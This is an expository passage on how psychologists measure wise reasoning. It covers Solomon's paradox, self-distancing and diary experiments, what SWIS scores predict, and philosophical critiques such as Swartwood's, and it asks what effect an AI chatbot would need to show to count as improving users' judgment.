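Comparing groups is much easier, because each group includes people having good days and people having bad ones, and these ups and downs largely cancel out. If researchers randomly assign 200 people to use a chatbot and 200 to think alone, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is only 0.07, assuming the same standard deviation. A difference of 0.2 points, too small to interpret for Maya alone, would then be fairly strong evidence of an effect.

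Measuring everyone beforehand helps only modestly, because scores on the two occasions correlate at just .48. At that correlation, subtracting each person's earlier score from their later one adds slightly more noise than it removes. Using the earlier score as a predictor in a regression works better, removing about 23 per cent of the unexplained variance.

### Solomon's paradox

Solomon's paradox is the finding that people reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. It is named after King Solomon, who was famous for the advice he gave others but managed his own affairs badly. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) tested the paradox in three experiments with 693 people.

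In the first experiment, 104 students in relationships imagined that either their own partner or their best friend's partner had admitted to being unfaithful. They thought about how the relationship would develop and then answered questions, such as how important it was to search for compromise. They also listed the outcomes they could foresee, and judges counted them. Those who had imagined a friend's problem scored more than one standard deviation higher than those who had imagined their own. The gap was about 0.9 standard deviations in the second experiment, with 120 students, and about 0.6 in the third, with 469 adults and a story about betrayal. Adults aged 60 to 80 showed the same gap as those aged 20 to 40.

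Later studies have mostly found smaller gaps. Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023), in *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, combined 20 comparisons from six papers and found an average gap of 0.32 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.42). The gap averaged 0.61 with questions like those Grossmann and Kross used but only 0.23 with the SWIS items. It was also about twice as large in samples of under 100 people as in larger ones (0.48 against 0.22). This pattern can arise when small studies are published mainly if they find an effect. Lin and colleagues did not test for publication bias, so even 0.32 may be too high.

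At least two of the six papers with SWIS results, by Huynh and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, asked people to rate how useful wise reasoning was, not how much they used it. Xu and colleagues note that Huynh's group found only a marginal overall gap, and that only humility showed the gap in both of that group's studies. Huynh and colleagues found no gap among people who strongly endorsed the pursuit of virtue, such as contributing to others.

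### Self-distancing

If people reason better about a friend's problem because they see it from further away, stepping back from their own problem should help too. *Boosting wisdom* (Kross and Grossmann, 2012) tested this in two experiments that interviewed people about issues that mattered to them. In the first, 57 students and recent graduates without jobs talked about how the recession would affect their careers. Half imagined the events unfolding before their own eyes, and the other half imagined watching them as a distant observer. In the second, 54 strongly liberal or conservative students predicted what would happen if their candidate lost the 2008 US presidential election, from the perspective of either an American living in the United States or an Icelander living in Iceland.

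Raters who didn't know which condition each transcript came from scored the transcripts for humility and for recognition that the future might change. Distanced participants scored higher on both, by about 0.7 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.9 in the second. These are large effects from small samples. In the Icelandic version, part of the gain in humility may come from playing the role, because someone speaking as an Icelander has a good reason to admit to knowing little about American politics.

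Grossmann and Kross used a simpler instruction in their second and third experiments. Some participants thought about their own problem in the first person, and others used their own name and "he" or "she". Maya, for example, would spend about a minute asking "Why is Maya so angry with her brother?" Using the third person raised scores by about 0.7 standard deviations among the students but only about 0.3 in the larger study.

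The full title of their paper states that self-distancing "eliminates" the gap between reasoning about oneself and about others, which is too strong. In the third experiment, people who distanced themselves from their own problem still scored slightly lower than people thinking about someone else's, and the difference was close to statistical significance (p = .07). When Grossmann and Kross pooled their samples, they estimated the remaining gap at 0.15 standard deviations, but the confidence interval (−0.98 to 1.28) is too wide to show that the gap is gone.

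### Training with a diary

In all these experiments, the researchers measured reasoning while people were following the instruction or just afterward. *Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues, 2021) tested whether practice would carry over to a new conflict with no instruction, in two experiments with 555 people in total.

The first lasted four weeks and involved 149 Canadians, most of them students. On days with a notable social event, they wrote about it in either the first person or the third person (using their own name). They averaged about nine entries each. A week before and a week after the diary period, they came to the laboratory and wrote about a recent conflict or irritating encounter. Two raters scored these texts on five themes, from 1 (theme absent) to 5 (several mentions, at least two of them in depth).

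Scores in the third-person group rose by 0.13 points on average, compared with 0.02 in the first-person group. Because the score is an average of five themes, a rise of 0.13 points is roughly what we would see if two in three people added one brief remark on a theme they had not mentioned before. The difference between the two groups' gains was statistically significant but small (r = .084). The groups' scores after training did not differ significantly when compared without accounting for their starting scores.

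The second experiment ran online for one week with 406 American and Canadian adults, and added a group that kept a diary without instructions about pronouns. This time scores rose in all three groups, by 0.31 points in the third-person group, 0.16 in the first-person group and 0.13 in the group without pronoun instructions. The gains again differed only slightly between groups (r = .045), but the third-person group now scored significantly higher than either of the others after training.

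People who had not practised self-distancing therefore improved about half as much as the third-person group. Keeping a diary may have helped them, or they may have become familiar with the task. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every group kept a diary. In a study that measured people before and after they used a chatbot, with no comparison group, a gain of this kind could easily look like an effect of the chatbot.

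Grossmann and colleagues write that confidence in the robustness of their findings awaits independent replication.

### Mood, awe and culture

Xu and colleagues examined whether mood helps explain Solomon's paradox. Their 399 participants reported slightly more positive feelings when thinking about a friend's conflict than about their own, and this accounted for a small part of the gap in how useful they rated the strategies. But people who gave the strategies higher ratings tended to report both more positive feelings (r = .34) and more negative ones (r = .20), so some respondents may have chosen high numbers throughout. If a good mood raises ratings, a chatbot that cheers Maya up could raise her score without helping her think.

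Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, also asked how useful the SWIS strategies would be, and compared people in China and the United States. In their first study, with 469 people, Americans rated the strategies higher for a friend's conflict than for their own (3.74 against 3.58), while Chinese participants rated them almost the same for both (3.97 and 3.92). The second study, with 378 people, produced a similar pattern. However, a direct test in the first study found no significant difference between the countries in the size of the gap, and Lin and colleagues didn't find one either, so these results don't show that the paradox is specifically Western.

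In their third study, Cheng and colleagues asked 321 Chinese adults to recall either an awe-inspiring experience, such as a magnificent landscape, or an ordinary one. Awe raised ratings for a friend's conflict from 4.02 to 4.16. For people's own conflicts, ratings were 3.97 after recalling awe and 4.05 after recalling something ordinary. Awe therefore produced Solomon's paradox, which people who recalled ordinary experiences did not show, and it did not help with the kind of problem Maya has.

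### The effect an AI tool would have to match

The table puts the self-distancing and diary results on one scale. The differences are approximate because they were converted from test statistics and group sizes.

| Intervention | People in the experiment | When researchers measured reasoning | Advantage in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant observer, recession (*Boosting wisdom*) | 57 | While following the instruction | 0.7 |
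| Icelander's viewpoint, election (*Boosting wisdom*) | 54 | While following the instruction | 0.9 |
| Third person, infidelity (Grossmann and Kross) | 120 | Just after following the instruction | 0.7 |
| Third person, betrayal (Grossmann and Kross) | 469 | Just after following the instruction | 0.3 |
| Four-week diary (Grossmann and colleagues) | 149 | A week later, on a recent conflict | 0.2, not significant |
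| One-week diary (Grossmann and colleagues) | 406 | A day later, on a recent conflict | 0.3 |

The right benchmark for an AI tool depends on when researchers test its users. If they score people during the conversation or straight after it, the tool should raise scores by at least 0.3 standard deviations, the gain from a one-minute instruction in the largest experiment to test one. If people have time to reflect before they are scored, the benchmark is much higher, at close to one standard deviation, which was the Berlin group's gain from conversation followed by reflection.

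If researchers instead give people a new follow-up problem to work through without the AI, the diary experiments are the better comparison, and the benchmark is 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.72, that is about 0.14 to 0.22 points on the SWIS, equivalent to raising three to five of the 21 answers by one point each. A smaller gain could still be real, but people might gain as much by writing about their day in the third person.

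## What do the scores predict?

An AI tool that raised people's SWIS scores by 0.2 points would do about as well as the one-week diary, but the gain would matter only if higher scores were linked to benefits outside the questionnaire. They correlate with healthier ways of handling emotions, warmer feelings towards opposing groups and more cooperative choices in games. Most of these correlations are weak, between about .1 and .3, and there is very little evidence on whether scores predict how people's real decisions turn out.

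What we can learn from a correlation depends on what the wise-reasoning score is compared with. If it is compared with another questionnaire or a reported attitude, the same person supplies both numbers, and a habit such as choosing high numbers can make them agree. Observed behaviour is stronger evidence. So is a report from someone else, such as a brother's account of a quarrel, because it doesn't depend on the test-taker's opinion of themselves.

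Even a genuine correlation of this size is of little use for predicting one person's score. At r = .20, one measure accounts for 4 per cent of the variance in the other. Someone who scores above average on the first has about a 56 per cent chance of scoring above average on the second, compared with 50 per cent if the measures were unrelated.

### Emotions and biases

Most of the evidence on the SWIS comes from Brienza and colleagues. Their ten samples total 4,463 people, which counts some people twice because they returned for a later study. Each participant completed only some of the measures, so most of the correlations below are based on 200 to 700 people.

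People with higher SWIS scores reported more reappraisal (r = .23), which means changing how one thinks about a situation to feel differently about it. They did not report hiding their feelings more (.05). They also reflected more on their feelings (.26) and brooded slightly more (.13), but the correlation with brooding fell to .06 once the researchers took reflection into account. Of these questionnaires, a general measure of perspective-taking had the highest correlation with SWIS scores (.48), which is unsurprising because several SWIS items measure almost the same thing.

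Two further tests measured bias. In the first, participants read four short stories about someone who did something good or bad in unusual circumstances, then rated how much the person's character and the situation had each influenced the behaviour. The researchers counted an answer as biased if it accepted only one of the two influences. The second test measured the bias blind spot, the tendency to see more bias in others than in oneself. Participants read a description of self-serving bias and rated how strongly they and the average American show it.

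| Correlation with | SWIS | Webster's scale | Ardelt's scale | Self-Transcendence Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased explanations of behaviour | −.11 | −.13 | −.04 | −.02 |
| Bias blind spot | −.01 | .25 | .18 | .19 |
| SWIS score | – | .39 | .21 | .19 |

Brienza and colleagues conclude that the global self-reports are subject to psychological biases and the SWIS is not. The blind spot results fit that conclusion, as do the SWIS's near-zero correlations with impression management and self-deception. The results for explaining behaviour don't fit it, because Webster's scale did at least as well as the SWIS. The SWIS's zero correlation with the blind spot is also only modest evidence in its favour. People with high SWIS scores did not have a smaller blind spot than others, as they should have if reasoning wisely about a conflict went with awareness of one's own biases.

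### Balance between goals

Sternberg and other theorists hold that wise people balance competing interests, so Brienza and colleagues looked for balance in people's own conflicts. Participants rated how important nine goals had been to them, from 0 to 5. Some goals were about influencing the other person, such as asserting oneself, and others about adjusting, such as going along with what the other person wants. The researchers averaged each kind and calculated:

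balance = (influence + adjustment) / 2 − |influence − adjustment|

If Maya gave influence a 4 and adjustment a 1, her balance would be 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. Raising adjustment to 3 would bring the balance to 3.5 − 1 = 2.5.

People with higher SWIS scores had more balanced goals. The three global self-reports together explained 6 per cent of the variance in balance, and adding the SWIS raised this to 19 per cent. Higher scores on Webster's and Ardelt's scales went with less balanced goals. The SWIS also predicted a more even division of blame between oneself and the other person, but it added only about 2 percentage points to the variance explained.

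In a further study, 300 people, mostly from North America and Britain, each described two different conflicts. SWIS scores correlated with balanced goals at .19 for the first conflict and .33 for the second, and with balanced blame at .14 for both. A short questionnaire of items from the three global scales had no positive correlation with either kind of balance. People also tended to have more balanced goals in whichever of their two conflicts they had reasoned about more wisely. That result is especially relevant to AI, since a chatbot can only help Maya by getting her to reason better than she otherwise would.

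However, the formula for "balance" largely measures willingness to adjust. For anyone who cares more about influence than adjustment, it simplifies to 1.5 × adjustment − 0.5 × influence, so one more point of adjustment raises the score three times as much as one less point of influence. This applies to the average participant, who rated influence at 4.1 and adjustment at 2.3. SWIS items such as "Tried my best to find a way to accommodate both of us" measure something very similar. Someone who chose high numbers throughout would also score high on both measures, but this can't fully explain the link between them, because high numbers on Webster's scale went with less balance.

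The correction on the article's last page concerns only the online supplement. It adds further analyses of how the items group together and a note clarifying how well the statistical models fitted the data. It lists no changes to the results described here.

### Cooperation

Brienza and colleagues also had some participants play two games. One was a prisoner's dilemma about fishing, where each player either takes a sustainable catch or trawls. The players do best together if both hold back, but either can gain by trawling while the other holds back. In the other game, participants decided how many of 400 chips to take from a common pot, knowing that the remaining chips would be doubled and shared. SWIS scores correlated with cooperation at .17 in the fishing game (261 people) and .12 in the chip game (225 people), though the second correlation fell just short of statistical significance.

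These choices are closer to behaviour than questionnaire answers are, but participants received the same pay whatever they chose, so Brienza and colleagues call them cooperative intentions.

Participants also reported what they had done in their own conflicts. Those with higher SWIS scores were more likely to report trying to solve the problem together with the other person (.24) and slightly less likely to report retaliating (−.13). Again, only one party to each conflict described it.

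In *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation*, Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel ran three experiments with over 1,000 people to examine how time to think affects cooperation. According to the University of Waterloo's *Want to co-operate effectively?* (2017), people who focused on their own immediate experience could become less cooperative when they had time to think, while people who considered the bigger picture kept cooperating. In *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership, Sustainability, Inequality*, Grossmann and Brienza (2018) also link wise reasoning to cooperation in public goods games, in which players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone.

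If the same holds for conversations with AI, an hour's discussion won't make everyone more cooperative. Maya could spend the hour going over her grievances and end up less willing to compromise with her brother than if she had written to him right away.

### Attitudes towards opposing groups

In *Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts*, Brienza, Kung and Chao (2021) studied people who belonged to one side of a public conflict. For example, they surveyed 298 Hong Kong Chinese during demonstrations over the growing number of visitors from mainland China, and 308 people at a Canadian university who were either Christian and heterosexual or lesbian, gay or bisexual. Participants read about the conflict, completed the SWIS about their own thoughts on it, and rated the groups involved. Most of the studies used a warmth scale from 0 to 100 for these ratings.

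In all five correlational studies, people with higher SWIS scores felt more positively towards the other side. The pooled correlation across 1,218 people was .21 (95 per cent confidence interval .15 to .27). Where people rated both groups, SWIS scores had no clear relation to warmth towards their own side, so high scorers weren't simply giving everyone higher ratings.

The Canadian study also included a general questionnaire on perspective-taking. Lesbian, gay and bisexual participants who scored higher on it reported more warmth only towards their own group, whereas those with higher SWIS scores reported more warmth towards Christians. This is some evidence for measuring the components of wise reasoning together, since perspective-taking alone may not extend to the opposing group.

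People who already like the other side may find it easier to see its point of view. So the researchers ran two experiments to test whether wise reasoning changes attitudes, using a short online exercise designed to prompt such reasoning.

The first experiment, on immigration, involved 776 white British and American adults. Those who did the exercise averaged 3.52 on the SWIS, compared with 3.18 for those who did not. They also showed a slightly smaller gap between their warmth towards fellow citizens and towards immigrants (p = .03), although neither rating differed significantly on its own. Participants could also sign up as volunteers and donate to charities that help new immigrants. The exercise had no robust effect on either, and sign-ups were, if anything, slightly lower.

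Brienza, Kung and Chao argue that the exercise raised donations indirectly, because it narrowed the gap in warmth and people with a smaller gap gave more. But the size of the gap was not randomly assigned. People with a smaller gap may have given more because they were already sympathetic to immigrants, in which case narrowing the gap in others would not raise donations.

The second experiment took place in 2020, when hostility towards Chinese and other Asian people had risen in the United States during the pandemic. It compared three groups of white Americans, 791 people in all:

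| Group | Average SWIS score | Warmth towards Chinese citizens and Asians |
|---|---|---|
| Wise reasoning exercise | 3.52 | 66.5 |
| Writing about one's own stance | 3.25 | 63.2 |
| No exercise | 3.05 | 62.6 |

The exercise group felt significantly warmer towards the outgroup than the other two groups combined. But the main test, whether the exercise narrowed the gap between ingroup and outgroup, was not significant (p = .165, or .083 with the preregistered one-tailed test). The exercise did weaken the link between conservatism and a wider gap.

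In these experiments, the exercise raised SWIS scores by 0.27 to 0.47 points, but attitudes moved by only a few points out of 100 and giving did not measurably change. A chatbot that raised scores by as much might have just as little effect on what Maya does. People who wrote only about their own stance (the middle row of the table) scored 0.2 points higher than people who wrote nothing, so almost any writing tool would look good if researchers compared it with writing nothing.

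### Feelings after a conflict

*Psychologists find a mindset that can foster positive feelings amid interpersonal conflict* (Ellwood, 2020) describes the two studies closest to Maya's situation, both by Johanna Peetz and Igor Grossmann. In the first, 243 people described a conflict they expected to have within two weeks and answered questions about how they were reasoning about it. Two weeks later, 196 of them reported that the conflict had happened.

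People who had reasoned more wisely beforehand felt closer to the other person afterwards and more positive about them. They were also more satisfied with how the conflict had unfolded and found more meaning in it. In the second study, with 234 people, those who had reasoned more wisely beforehand again found more meaning, and they also felt more fairly treated.

The researchers measured reasoning before the conflict, so a good outcome can't have affected people's memory of how they reasoned, as it could if they were asked about a past quarrel. People who were already on good terms with the other person might still reason more wisely and feel closer later, so it helps that the first study also measured closeness at the start.

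Wise reasoning had no direct effect on the outcome of the conflict in either study. Peetz and Grossmann suggest that its benefits may lie in how people reflect on their experiences rather than in objectively better experiences. Maya might therefore feel closer to her brother after the argument without being any nearer to a decision about their father. Her brother might not feel closer to her, and neither study asked the other person in the conflict.

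Grossmann and Brienza mention a national American study in which people with a wiser general outlook showed increases in positive emotions and life satisfaction over 20 years. A general outlook is further removed than a SWIS score from how someone reasons on a single evening, and life satisfaction is again self-reported.

### Do measures of wisdom agree with one another?

All of this evidence would be easier to combine if the instruments measured the same thing. When Glück and colleagues gave three global self-reports and a Berlin task to the same Austrian adults, most of the correlations were low:

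| | Webster's scale | Ardelt's scale | Self-Transcendence Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardelt's scale | .26 | – | – |
| Self-Transcendence Inventory | .50 | .58 | – |
| Berlin task | .23 | .25 | .30 |

Unreliable scores explain little of the low correlation between Webster's and Ardelt's scales. Dividing the observed correlation of .26 by √(.90 × .86), where .90 and .86 are the scales' reliabilities, gives an estimated correlation of only about .30 between perfectly reliable versions. When Glück and colleagues analysed all the subscales together, they found three factors that largely corresponded to Webster's scale, Ardelt's scale and the Berlin task. The factors correlated at .11 to .17, which is little evidence of a single underlying quality.

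Older participants scored lower on Ardelt's scale (−.17) but slightly higher on Webster's (.15, just short of significance). Scores on a test of inductive reasoning correlated positively with Ardelt's scale (.22) and negatively with Webster's (−.15). The choice of scale could therefore reverse a researcher's conclusion about whether wisdom declines with age, or whether clever people are wiser, even with the same participants.

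In a study by Glück and colleagues, 47 people nominated as wise scored higher than the other participants on all four measures, by between about half and nine-tenths of a standard deviation. The researchers had advertised for nominations in newspapers and on the radio. This is the best evidence from other people's reports, but some nominators barely knew the person they had nominated, and the nominees were better educated than the other participants. After the researchers controlled for education and vocabulary, the difference on the Berlin task was no longer quite significant. The study did not include the SWIS.

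The agreement between the SWIS and coded accounts matters most for research on AI, but it is weak. In the Crimea study by Brienza and colleagues, people's reports of how they had reasoned correlated with raters' scores for their texts at only about .19. Raters gave higher scores to people who said they had looked for compromise or considered change, but not significantly higher scores to people who said they had questioned their own opinion. A chatbot could therefore raise Maya's SWIS score without raising the score raters give her writing, or the reverse, and a study that used only one measure would miss this.

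A single SWIS score also could not agree closely with a measure of someone's general character. In the study where people described two conflicts in one sitting, their two scores correlated at just .29.

### Which criteria are missing?

| Criterion | What the studies found | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Other questionnaires | Higher SWIS scores go with reappraisal (.23) and perspective-taking (.48) | Well supported, but the same person answers both |
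| Reported goals and attitudes | Correlations of .14 to .33 with balance and .21 with warmth towards the other side | Repeated across several samples; experiments found small or mixed effects |
| Behaviour | Correlations of .12 and .17 in games without real stakes; no clear effect of an exercise on donations | Weakly supported |
| Other people's judgments | A correlation of .19 with raters' scores; people nominated as wise score higher on other measures | Weakly supported for the SWIS |
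| Later outcomes of real decisions | More closeness and meaning after a conflict, but no direct effect on its outcome | Almost no evidence |

The last row matters most for judging an AI tool. None of these studies followed people through a decision like Maya's to find out whether they later regretted it, whether their agreement lasted, or what the other people affected thought of it. None collected reports from both sides of a family quarrel on whether they had repaired it.

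Such a study would need to be large. How things turn out for Maya's father depends on his hip, the quality of the home and a good deal of luck, so even a real benefit of better reasoning would probably produce only a small correlation. Detecting a correlation of .15 four times out of five takes about 350 people, and a correlation of .10 takes nearly 800. Participants would all have to be facing a serious decision and be willing to answer questions months later, and the researchers would ideally reach their siblings too.

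## Does a higher score mean a better judgment?

A study that followed families for months would show how their decisions turned out, but it wouldn't settle whether they judged well, because a sensible decision can turn out badly and a foolish one well. A wise-reasoning score can't settle that either. Maya scored 0 out of 8 on one day and 7 on another, and on both days she wanted to move her father into a care home. If he would be better off at home, she was wrong both times. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how serious this problem is, but both give reasons to read the score as evidence of how someone thought, not of whether they were right.

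### Swartwood's argument

The philosopher Jason Swartwood argues in *Can we measure practical wisdom?* (2020) that none of the Berlin tasks, Ardelt's scale or the measures of wise reasoning measures practical wisdom, which Swartwood defines as reliably grasping what one ought to do, all things considered, in particular situations. A lawyer could tell Maya what she is legally free to do, and a doctor could tell her where her father would be safest. It would take practical wisdom to work out what she should do given this and everything else that matters.

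The argument has five premises:

1. We can be confident that a test measures a high-level achievement, or a component of one, only if its designers have tied it to a clear and representative account of success.
2. Practical wisdom is a high-level achievement.
3. Success in practical wisdom means seeing what the right decision is in a particular situation, once everything that matters has been weighed.
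4. A test therefore earns our confidence as a measure of practical wisdom, or of a component of it, only if its designers have tied it to success in such decisions.
5. Nobody has tied the existing measures to success in such decisions.

It follows that we can't be confident that they measure practical wisdom or its components.

Swartwood supports the first premise with examples from chess and teaching. Chess players have ratings based on their tournament results, so researchers can check any proposed test of skill against those ratings. Choosing the best move in a given position is a good test, but remembering positions is a poor one. In early studies, experts didn't think any further ahead than novices. Researchers could discover this only because everyone agrees on what it means to win at chess.

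The teaching example is closer to wise reasoning. In a study of more than 3,000 teachers, trained raters watched videos of lessons and scored good practices, such as giving useful feedback. These scores did not correlate significantly with how much pupils learned, although the study's main measure, which included pupils' past results, did. This may be because good teaching depends heavily on context, since a critical remark that spurs one pupil on may discourage another. Raters who look for perspective-taking in Maya's letter are also scoring general good practices, and context matters at least as much in wise reasoning as in teaching.

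Swartwood accepts that the measures capture something relevant, but argues that the features they score are prerequisites for wisdom, much as knowing the rules is a prerequisite for chess expertise. Beginners know the rules too, so a test of the rules would not measure expertise. Swartwood also considers the list of features incomplete and too vague. Huckleberry Finn, deciding whether to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, might consider many perspectives and still conclude that Jim is someone's property and should be sent back.

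In another of Swartwood's cases, a teacher named Maryam suspects that her friend's three-year-old son is autistic. The friend distrusts psychologists and has made it clear that she doesn't want Maryam's opinion, but early help could make a great difference to the boy. Maryam easily understands her friend's perspective, but she finds it hard to decide how much her friend's feelings should count against the child's needs. She can't work that out from any of the four components of wise reasoning.

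A swindler who wanted Maya's father's house could get full marks by thinking carefully about how each family member saw things, admitting what he didn't know, planning for several outcomes, and proposing an arrangement everyone could accept.

#### Objections

Swartwood's complaint is that wisdom measures may fail to separate people who differ greatly in practical wisdom. In response to the worry that this demands too much precision, Swartwood grants that a chess test would still be good if it couldn't separate the very best players from one another.

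Another objection is that researchers can identify experts without knowing the right answers. One method is to look for people who distinguish between different cases and treat similar cases alike. Swartwood replies that a chess player could follow subtle rules with perfect consistency and lose every game. Besides, deciding which cases are similar in the ways that matter already takes wisdom.

Swartwood's premises show that we lack grounds for confidence that the scales measure practical wisdom. They don't establish Swartwood's stronger claim that the scales do not measure it. Researchers could also get some evidence without a full account of right action. Almost everyone now agrees that Huck should not turn Jim in, so a study could test whether high scorers choose better in cases this clear. Such a study could show that a measure is useless, but it couldn't show that high scorers judge well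 in harder cases like that of Maya's father, about which reasonable people disagree.

#### What Swartwood recommends

Swartwood describes three ways psychologists could respond. They could say they are studying a different kind of wisdom, hope for better measures, or keep studying practical wisdom without trying to measure it.

Swartwood prefers the third option. Giving up on practical wisdom would lose the link between wisdom and good decisions, which is why most people care about wisdom. Better measures seem unlikely because no set of rules can specify what to do in every situation. Swartwood compares the study of wisdom to evolutionary theory, which can explain how the platypus arose but can't predict which animals will arise next. Philosophers could work out which abilities practical wisdom requires, and psychologists could study how people develop them.

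This is reasonable advice for a theory of wisdom, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether a chatbot is good for its users. That person needs an outcome measure, even an imperfect one, and needs to know how much they can conclude from it.

### The common wisdom model

Psychologists had already begun to include morality in their definition of wisdom. In July 2019, wisdom researchers met in Toronto to settle their disagreements, guided by a survey of scientists in the field (Grossmann, Weststrate and Ardelt, *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*, 2020). The resulting common wisdom model defines wisdom as the morally grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving.

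The University of Waterloo summarises the strategies in the metacognitive part as staying humble about one's knowledge, adapting to the context, and considering and trying to balance several viewpoints. The moral part consists of aspirations to balance one's own interests with other people's, pursue the truth, and keep in mind people's shared humanity.

Under this definition the swindler is not wise, however well he reasons. But he would still score high on the SWIS, because it has no items on honesty or on whether a person's aims are decent.

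The moral part is also vague. In *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking* (2021), Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues welcome its inclusion but complain that phrases such as "shared humanity" can mean very different things in practice. They add that the psychologists' reply to critics, *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*, only repeats these phrases. Maya and her brother could both sincerely aim to balance everyone's interests and still disagree about the care home.

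It is also unclear how the model's two parts, moral aspirations and good reasoning, are related. Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, point out that the model sometimes treats moral aspirations as the motive for good reasoning and sometimes as something good reasoning makes effective. If the two are independent, some people will mean well but reason badly, and others will be skilled manipulators.

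Even the model's supporters disagree about the role of morality in wisdom. Kristjánsson and colleagues report that Grossmann considers the moral part of the model underspecified, and that Justin Brienza, who led the development of the SWIS, doubts whether wisdom requires moral grounding.

### Claiming less

Psychologists can avoid much of the criticism by claiming only that they measure reasoning. In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, Glück (2020) suggests calling the common model a model of wise reasoning, just as the Berlin group said it measured wisdom-related knowledge, not wisdom itself. Glück, who has studied wisdom for over twenty years, expects that she could give a high-scoring answer to a problem described to her, but admits that in family quarrels and long meetings she sometimes yells and slams doors, or wants to.

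The narrower claim is more accurate, but it doesn't fully answer Swartwood, who also denies that the scales measure the *reasoning* component of practical wisdom. Calling reasoning "wise" means calling it good, and someone still has to show that people who reason this way decide better. Researchers have not always made the narrower claim either. Swartwood quotes a 2019 article in which Grossmann and two colleagues say they adopt Aristotle's notion of practical wisdom.

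Glück agrees that recognising a wise solution may take a lot of wisdom, so she proposes four other ways to check a model of wisdom: comparing it with what ordinary people mean by wisdom, comparing it with what experts mean, testing its predictions, and using thought experiments. For example, a researcher might ask whether we would call someone wise if they knew a lot about life but didn't care about other people. These checks can show whether a model fits our idea of wisdom, but not whether Maya's decision was good, because people can agree on what wisdom looks like and all be wrong about what she should do.

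### Compassion and self-control

Monika Ardelt helped write the common model but thinks it leaves out too much. Laber-Warren reports in *What is wisdom, and can it be taught?* (2026) that Ardelt thinks Baltes and Grossmann both wrongly excluded emotional skills from wisdom. Ardelt's own scale includes compassion.

Adding compassion to the measure would help with the swindler if he answered honestly, but a person could still score high and judge badly. Swartwood's example is a doctor who hides a terminal diagnosis to spare the patient distress, which is compassionate but may well be unwise. Maya's compassion for her father could lead her to move him somewhere safe or to let him stay where he wants to be. Kristjánsson and colleagues also ask why compassion should be part of wisdom when other appropriate emotions, such as indignation at injustice, are not. In their view, wisdom regulates emotions,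 and compassion can hardly regulate itself.

In *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, Glück and Weststrate (2022) give emotion a different role. In their model, people know things about life and themselves, can see the limits of that knowledge and consider other perspectives, and can reflect on their own thinking. Whether they use this knowledge and these abilities in a difficult situation depends on how curious and open they are, how much they care about others, and how well they manage their emotions. Someone who is furious or cares only about winning can't or won't draw on everything they know.

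This would explain why Maya scored 0 on one day and 7 on another. She knew on both days that her brother had watched their mother die in hospital, but on the bad day she may have been too angry to think of it. It would also explain Solomon's paradox, since people are less angry about a friend's quarrel than about their own.

The evidence for the model is still thin. Glück and Weststrate found that the more of its components two wisdom measures share, the more highly the measures tend to correlate (a rank correlation of .78). But this finding rests on only ten published correlations, and the low correlations between measures were one reason they developed the model. They also note that no study has tested whether knowledge about life is related to wisdom.

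Another of their findings is more encouraging for coded accounts. They scored interviews about difficult events in people's lives by the criteria of four theories of wisdom. The four sets of scores correlated at about .70 to .80, although the theories' usual tests mostly correlated below .30. Untrained students who rated the same transcripts by their own idea of wisdom largely agreed with these scores (above .60). Glück and Weststrate conclude that the theories are more compatible than the tests suggest. The scores may also have agreed because articulate, likeable speakers made a good impression on everyone.

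If the model is right, a chatbot could raise Maya's score just by calming her down. That might help her, but it would not mean she had learned to reason better, and the effect might not last until her next argument with her brother.

### When more is worse

On the SWIS, every extra point on any item raises the total. The Waterloo codes work the same way up to their maximum. Aristotle thought a virtue lies between too much and too little of something, and Kristjánsson and colleagues criticise psychologists who assume that more of a good trait is always better. For each of the four components, one can easily find a case in which more would be worse.

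| Component | Situation | What more of it could lead Maya to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search for compromise | Her brother will accept the care home only if their father signs the house over to him | Offer her brother half the house |
| Intellectual humility | Two doctors and a pharmacist say that her father must not combine two of his medicines, but her brother has read online that it is safe | Treat the question as open and let her father go on taking both |
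| Perspective-taking | Her father is on the floor, bleeding and confused | Consider how he, her brother and the neighbours would feel about an ambulance before calling one |
| Recognition of uncertainty and change | The family has agreed on a home, which will hold its one free room until Friday | Keep thinking of ways in which things might change until the room has gone |

In the first case, Maya could truthfully give herself a 5 for "Tried my best to find a way to accommodate both of us". But half the house is not hers to offer, and the SWIS items don't mention her father, who would lose it.

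Humility can also become an excuse for staying ignorant. Swartwood (2022), in *Philosophical Foundations for the Study of Wisdom*, imagines Carmen, who knows that she doesn't know how to handle the hard decisions in her life. She is wiser than someone unaware of their own ignorance, but if she is content to stay ignorant, she lacks practical wisdom and even the desire for it.

Some evidence suggests that people see a middle level as best, at least for empathy. Glück and Weststrate cite a study in which participants watched videos of people giving advice and judged those with an intermediate amount of empathy to be the wisest.

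#### Could raters take the situation into account?

One reply is that giving away half the house isn't a real compromise and ignoring a pharmacist isn't real humility. Swartwood similarly describes a virtue as responding to something important in the right ways, at the right times and for the right reasons. An honest person, for example, doesn't tell an angry mob where its victim is hiding. If the components of wise reasoning were virtues in this sense, nobody could have too much of them. The common model gives this reply some support because it includes adapting to context.

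Raters could apply this idea by crediting compromise only where it is appropriate. Berlin raters already do something similar when they compare each answer with an ideal one.

Context-sensitive scoring would handle the four cases in the table, because nearly all raters would agree that Maya should call the ambulance. It would work much less well for the care home decision. A rater who believes that old people have a right to take risks in their own homes might think Maya gives up too little, and a rater who has seen a parent die after a fall might think she gives up too much. Her score would depend partly on whether the rater shared her opinion. Training the raters to agree would make the scores more consistent without showing that the view they learned was correct.

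A score that ignores context will sometimes reward bad judgment. Raters can take context into account, but then they have to rely on their own judgment about the very question that has no agreed answer.

### Considering a view and getting it right

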